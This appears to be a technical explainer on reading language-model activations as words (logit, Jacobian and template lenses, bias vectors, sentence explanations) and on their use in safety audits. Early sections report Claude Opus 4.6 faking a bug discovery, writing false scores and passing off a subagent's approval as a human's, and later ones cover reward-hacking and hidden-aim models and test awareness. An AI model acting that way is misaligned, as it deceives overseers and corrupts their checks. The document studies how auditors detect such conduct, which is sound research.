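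### Choosing words in advance

An analyst who takes the top 25 words at 25 layers for each token of a 5,000-token transcript has over three million entries to choose from, and some of them will probably look sinister by chance.

This makes it hard to weigh the four examples that Gurnee and colleagues give from safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, Opus failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted a bug and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where its plan changed, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before Opus had written anything about deception. In another, "manipulation" appeared as Opus wrote false values into a file of performance scores.

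In the other two examples, "secret" appeared after a tool returned a wrong answer, which Opus then silently corrected, and "fraud" appeared when Opus passed off its own subagent's approval as a human's. These words fit what Opus did, but the researchers already knew what it had done when they read them. "Hiding" also has an innocent explanation. It appeared before the tool had returned anything, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to an instruction that described tool calls as private.

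Mentioning a subject can be enough to make it appear in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence after a prompt that named a concept. On most trials the concept reached the top of the readout at some point during the copying, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised that share only modestly. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference compared with only mentioning it. An audit should therefore compare the suspicious transcript with one that covers the same subjects but lacks the behaviour.

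The analyst can also choose the words in advance. To measure whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability of two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared this score with the results of a separate method that describes activations in sentences. The score separated the positions this method flagged from the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

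They also rewrote the prompts in 11 sets of evaluations to look more like real use. The average score fell in every set, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. This is good evidence that the score responds to how artificial a prompt seems. But the score would also be high in an ordinary conversation about novels, and only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than normal conversations with Claude.

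### Models trained to misbehave

Models with a known flaw provide a fairer test. One such model had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting weaknesses in how a task is scored. Its developers trained it on documents describing these exploits, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it began to use them. Later safety training only partly fixed the problem.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each of the three stages with a normal model that had none of this training. They used 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each reply to begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the readout's top ten at that token. For a request to write a program that checks credit-card numbers, the normal model's readout included "code" and "request", while the other three models' readouts included "fake", "fraud" and "secretly".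 Across all 40 requests, the normal model's readouts contained almost none of the suspicious words.

The second model had learned to exploit biases it attributed to the reward models used in training, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and it hid this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens's top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared when the researchers applied the Jacobian lens to a model without the hidden aim, or the logit lens to the model with it.

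In the reward-hacking model, the suspicious words appeared in the readouts as soon as it had trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat. They could therefore reflect what the documents were about, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. But the words became more common after reinforcement learning and less common after safety training, and didn't appear on requests unrelated to coding, as one would expect if they tracked a tendency to cheat on code.

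The evidence from the second model is harder to interpret. "Reward" and "bias" appeared regardless of the question, so training may simply have shifted the model's activations by a constant.

### Traces of narrow finetuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured such constant shifts in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had been finetuned, or trained further, on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. The researchers ran each finetuned model and its original version on the same 10,000 unrelated texts, subtracted the original's activations from the finetuned model's, and averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. The result is a difference of means whose two classes are versions of a model instead of sets of texts.

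The logit lens and Patchscope turn these vectors into words. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records what the model repeats next. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, Patchscope's list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

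The differences also work as bias vectors. When the researchers asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding its vector made it write about cat coffee.

The researchers guarded against reading too much into the words by giving the results to a GPT-5 agent that didn't know how the models had been trained. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and specific details over 30 times better. It received steered text as well as lists of words, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lists contributed on their own.

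The researchers suspect the shift is a form of overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. Removing the shift made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly prevented the shift.

Models trained to have a planted behaviour may therefore make lenses look more useful than they are, as sleeper agents may for linear probes. A bad habit picked up during broad training might not leave such an obvious trace. This objection applies less to the blackmail and fabricated-bug cases, which involved production models in which nobody had deliberately planted the behaviour.

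### Answers the model doesn't give

A readout can also contain an answer that the model never gives. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* found that when models counted the characters in a word, the correct count could be visible in the middle of the network before later layers suppressed it. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model never computed the right one.

Readers can easily mistake a discarded early guess for a suppressed answer. A philosophy student taught by Lincroft and colleagues wrote a prompt with the pairs "man: woman", "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several layers, but the final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The model might have suppressed a stereotype, or "steward" might just have been an early guess that later layers replaced with a better one.

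To test suppression by intervention, Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it. For example, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France. They then asked Claude to name either the country or a country the sentence was not describing.

Removing the direction for "France" about halfway through the model barely affected Claude's ability to name France. But across 63 items of this kind, removing the implied answer's direction at that point made Claude roughly five times as likely to give that answer when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing an equal amount of the direction for something else in the same category, such as another country, had a significantly smaller effect. Near the end of the model, removing the implied answer's direction made Claude less likely to give that answer, whether it was told to name it or avoid it.

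"France" in the middle layers can help the model avoid outputting "France", while in later layers it means the model is preparing to output it. An analyst who sees the word in a list can't tell which role it has without an intervention.

Some words in the readout may have no role. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food prices low. They then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, far more strongly than when the reply began with the preferred option.

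Sonnet never went on to defend its original preference. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had rejected, and in nearly all the others it ended its reply. "BUT" might reflect an objection that later layers override, or something with no influence on the reply. Removing the "BUT" direction and checking whether the reply changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Reading a bias vector as words

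To read a bias vector v, a researcher multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

W_U · v

This gives each token a score, highest for the tokens that v promotes most and lowest for those it suppresses most. If the model added v just before the unembedding matrix, with no normalisation, these scores would equal the changes in the logits.

Normalisation makes the calculation approximate. In the earlier three-token example, v = (0, 2) has dot products of 0 with "million", 2 with "billion" and −2 with the comma. Suppose the model divides its final activation by the activation's length, so that the activation (2, 1) gives logits of 0.89, 0.45 and −1.34. Adding v changes the activation to (2, 3), which gives logits of 0.55, 0.83 and −1.39.

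"Million" loses 0.34 even though its dot product with v is zero, and the comma loses only 0.05. Adding v makes the activation longer, so normalisation shrinks what was already there. The error is small when v is short compared with the activation. The normalisation's learned constants can also change the order of the list, so it is better to apply them to v before taking the dot products.

A bigger problem is that W_U · v ignores the later layers, as the logit lens does. Multiplying v by the Jacobian lens's matrix J before applying W_U accounts for these layers' average effect, although J describes small changes and bias vectors are often large.

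The offset that all activations share can also hide what a vector represents. Suppose fantasy stories have an average activation of (10, 1) and sports stories (10, −1), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "dragon" and (0, −1) for "goal". In both genres, "the" scores 10 and the other two words score 1 or −1, so "the" ranks first. After mean-centring, the fantasy vector is (0, 1) and the sports vector is (0, −1), so the top words are "dragon" and "goal" respectively.

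### Vectors that work but can't be read

Even a correctly centred vector may produce a meaningless list of tokens. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving a word's past tense, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average without them. Some vectors gave over 90% accuracy when added to a prompt with no examples, but their top 50 tokens were incoherent.

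This makes sense if the vector represents the task rather than the answer. The past tense of "walk" is "walked" and that of "sing" is "sang", so a constant vector can't point towards the correct answer for every verb. It can only help the later layers apply the right rule.

Nadaf's other, more surprising main result is that steering can work where the logit lens doesn't find the correct answer. He applied the lens to ordinary prompts, without the vector, and checked whether the correct answer was in the top ten at any layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked on more than 10% of examples, but the lens found the answer in fewer than 10% even at its best layer. The reverse happened in only three combinations.

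However, the two tests measure slightly different things. For most tasks, steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens test counted only the very next token. A model that writes a quotation mark before the answer could therefore pass the steering test and fail the lens test. The lens was also applied to activations that the vector hadn't changed. If the vector causes the model to do the task, those activations may not have contained the answer.

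Nadaf tested whether a better decoder could find the missing answers. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of the 14 gaps counted in that part of the study, and he takes this to rule out a change of coordinates between layers. But the lens's matrix was diagonal, so it could only stretch or shift each coordinate, not undo a rotation. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten main cases, so the logit lens failed partly because it couldn't read information that was present in the activations.

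Gurnee and colleagues found that readable directions matter much more when a model has to report a concept. To make a vector for each concept, they took Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector as a sum of 16 Jacobian lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance.

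They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item's vector for another item's. When they used only the readable part of the vector, the new item reached the top five predictions on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the unreadable part. Both parts were scaled to the same standard size.

In another experiment, they compared a lens directly with a linear discriminant. They computed the difference of means between, for example, Python and JavaScript code, and removed the part made of Jacobian lens directions. They then showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens readout, but the discriminant's score hardly changed.

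Sentences in the past tense had the opposite effect, raising the discriminant's score by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the ranking. So the lens showed what Claude had been told to imagine, while the discriminant showed what the text was like. Claude continues text in the correct tense, so it can use a property whose name doesn't appear in the readout. A researcher should therefore also try a probe and an intervention before concluding that a model lacks some information.

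### A linear discriminant for each word

Gurnee and colleagues also use linear discriminants to extend the Jacobian lens to words that have no token of their own, such as "blackmail". They call this a template lens.

They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that stop just before each word would naturally appear. For a word w, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages to get μ_w, and then computed

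(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and λ is a small number. This is LDA with shrinkage. It separates texts in which the model is about to say w from the rest, and the resulting direction can be used both to read w and as a bias vector.

Stein's lemma, which linked the Jacobian lens to regression, also implies that the template for a single-token word should be close to its Jacobian lens direction. The lemma's assumptions don't hold exactly here either, but the templates work well. In the blackmail test, the template lens showed the whole word "blackmail". When Claude had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". Neither name has its own token, and swapping the names' first fragments didn't work.

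On questions with a hidden intermediate word, the Jacobian lens became much worse as the word got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens.

LDA does better here than the earlier comparisons would suggest, and one likely reason is the amount of data. A few hundred passages for each of 12,700 words provide millions of activations for estimating the covariance matrix, while some of the steering studies had only a few hundred.

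The template lens still has some of the problems of other fitted lenses. It sometimes skips to the final answer in early layers, and certain words appear in its lists whether or not they are relevant. Gurnee and colleagues removed those words, which helped but isn't a principled solution. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary in advance, so the method can't find a concept that nobody listed.

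### Explanations in sentences

A language model can also learn to describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model they were studying. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which eventually account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

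Sentences can express how concepts relate, which a list of words can't. For example, one explanation of an activation from the blackmail test described the situation as constructed to manipulate the model. But generating these explanations takes far more compute than a lens, and they can contain made-up details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text or the name of the wrong Korean king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

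Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with sentence explanations by giving them to an automated investigator, which assessed 18 claims about six transcripts from Opus 4.6. A judge scored each assessment out of 10. On four of the transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with the explanations. This is impressive for a method that takes so little compute, especially because the correct answers came from the study that introduced the explanations, and the investigator could use the lens at only one layer.

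The lens did much worse on the other two transcripts. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus answered 42. The investigator had to decide, among other things, whether Opus suspected a test. The lens produced words such as "reward" and "contestant", which the investigator considered weak evidence. The average score on this transcript was 4.5 with the lens and 10 with the explanations.

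Sentence explanations may have an unfair advantage in some audits, because the explainer starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an explainer on a version of the reward-pleasing model. It helped an auditing agent find the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder did not. But the explainer retained what the model had learned about its own biases, so it could have mentioned them even if the activation didn't contain them.

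Better outside evidence exists for the other difficult transcript, in which a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at 3 am and Opus replied in Russian. According to the sentence explanations, Opus represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens showed nothing specifically Russian that early, so the investigator using it rejected the claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and Opus still answered in Russian. They then found examples in its training data in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.
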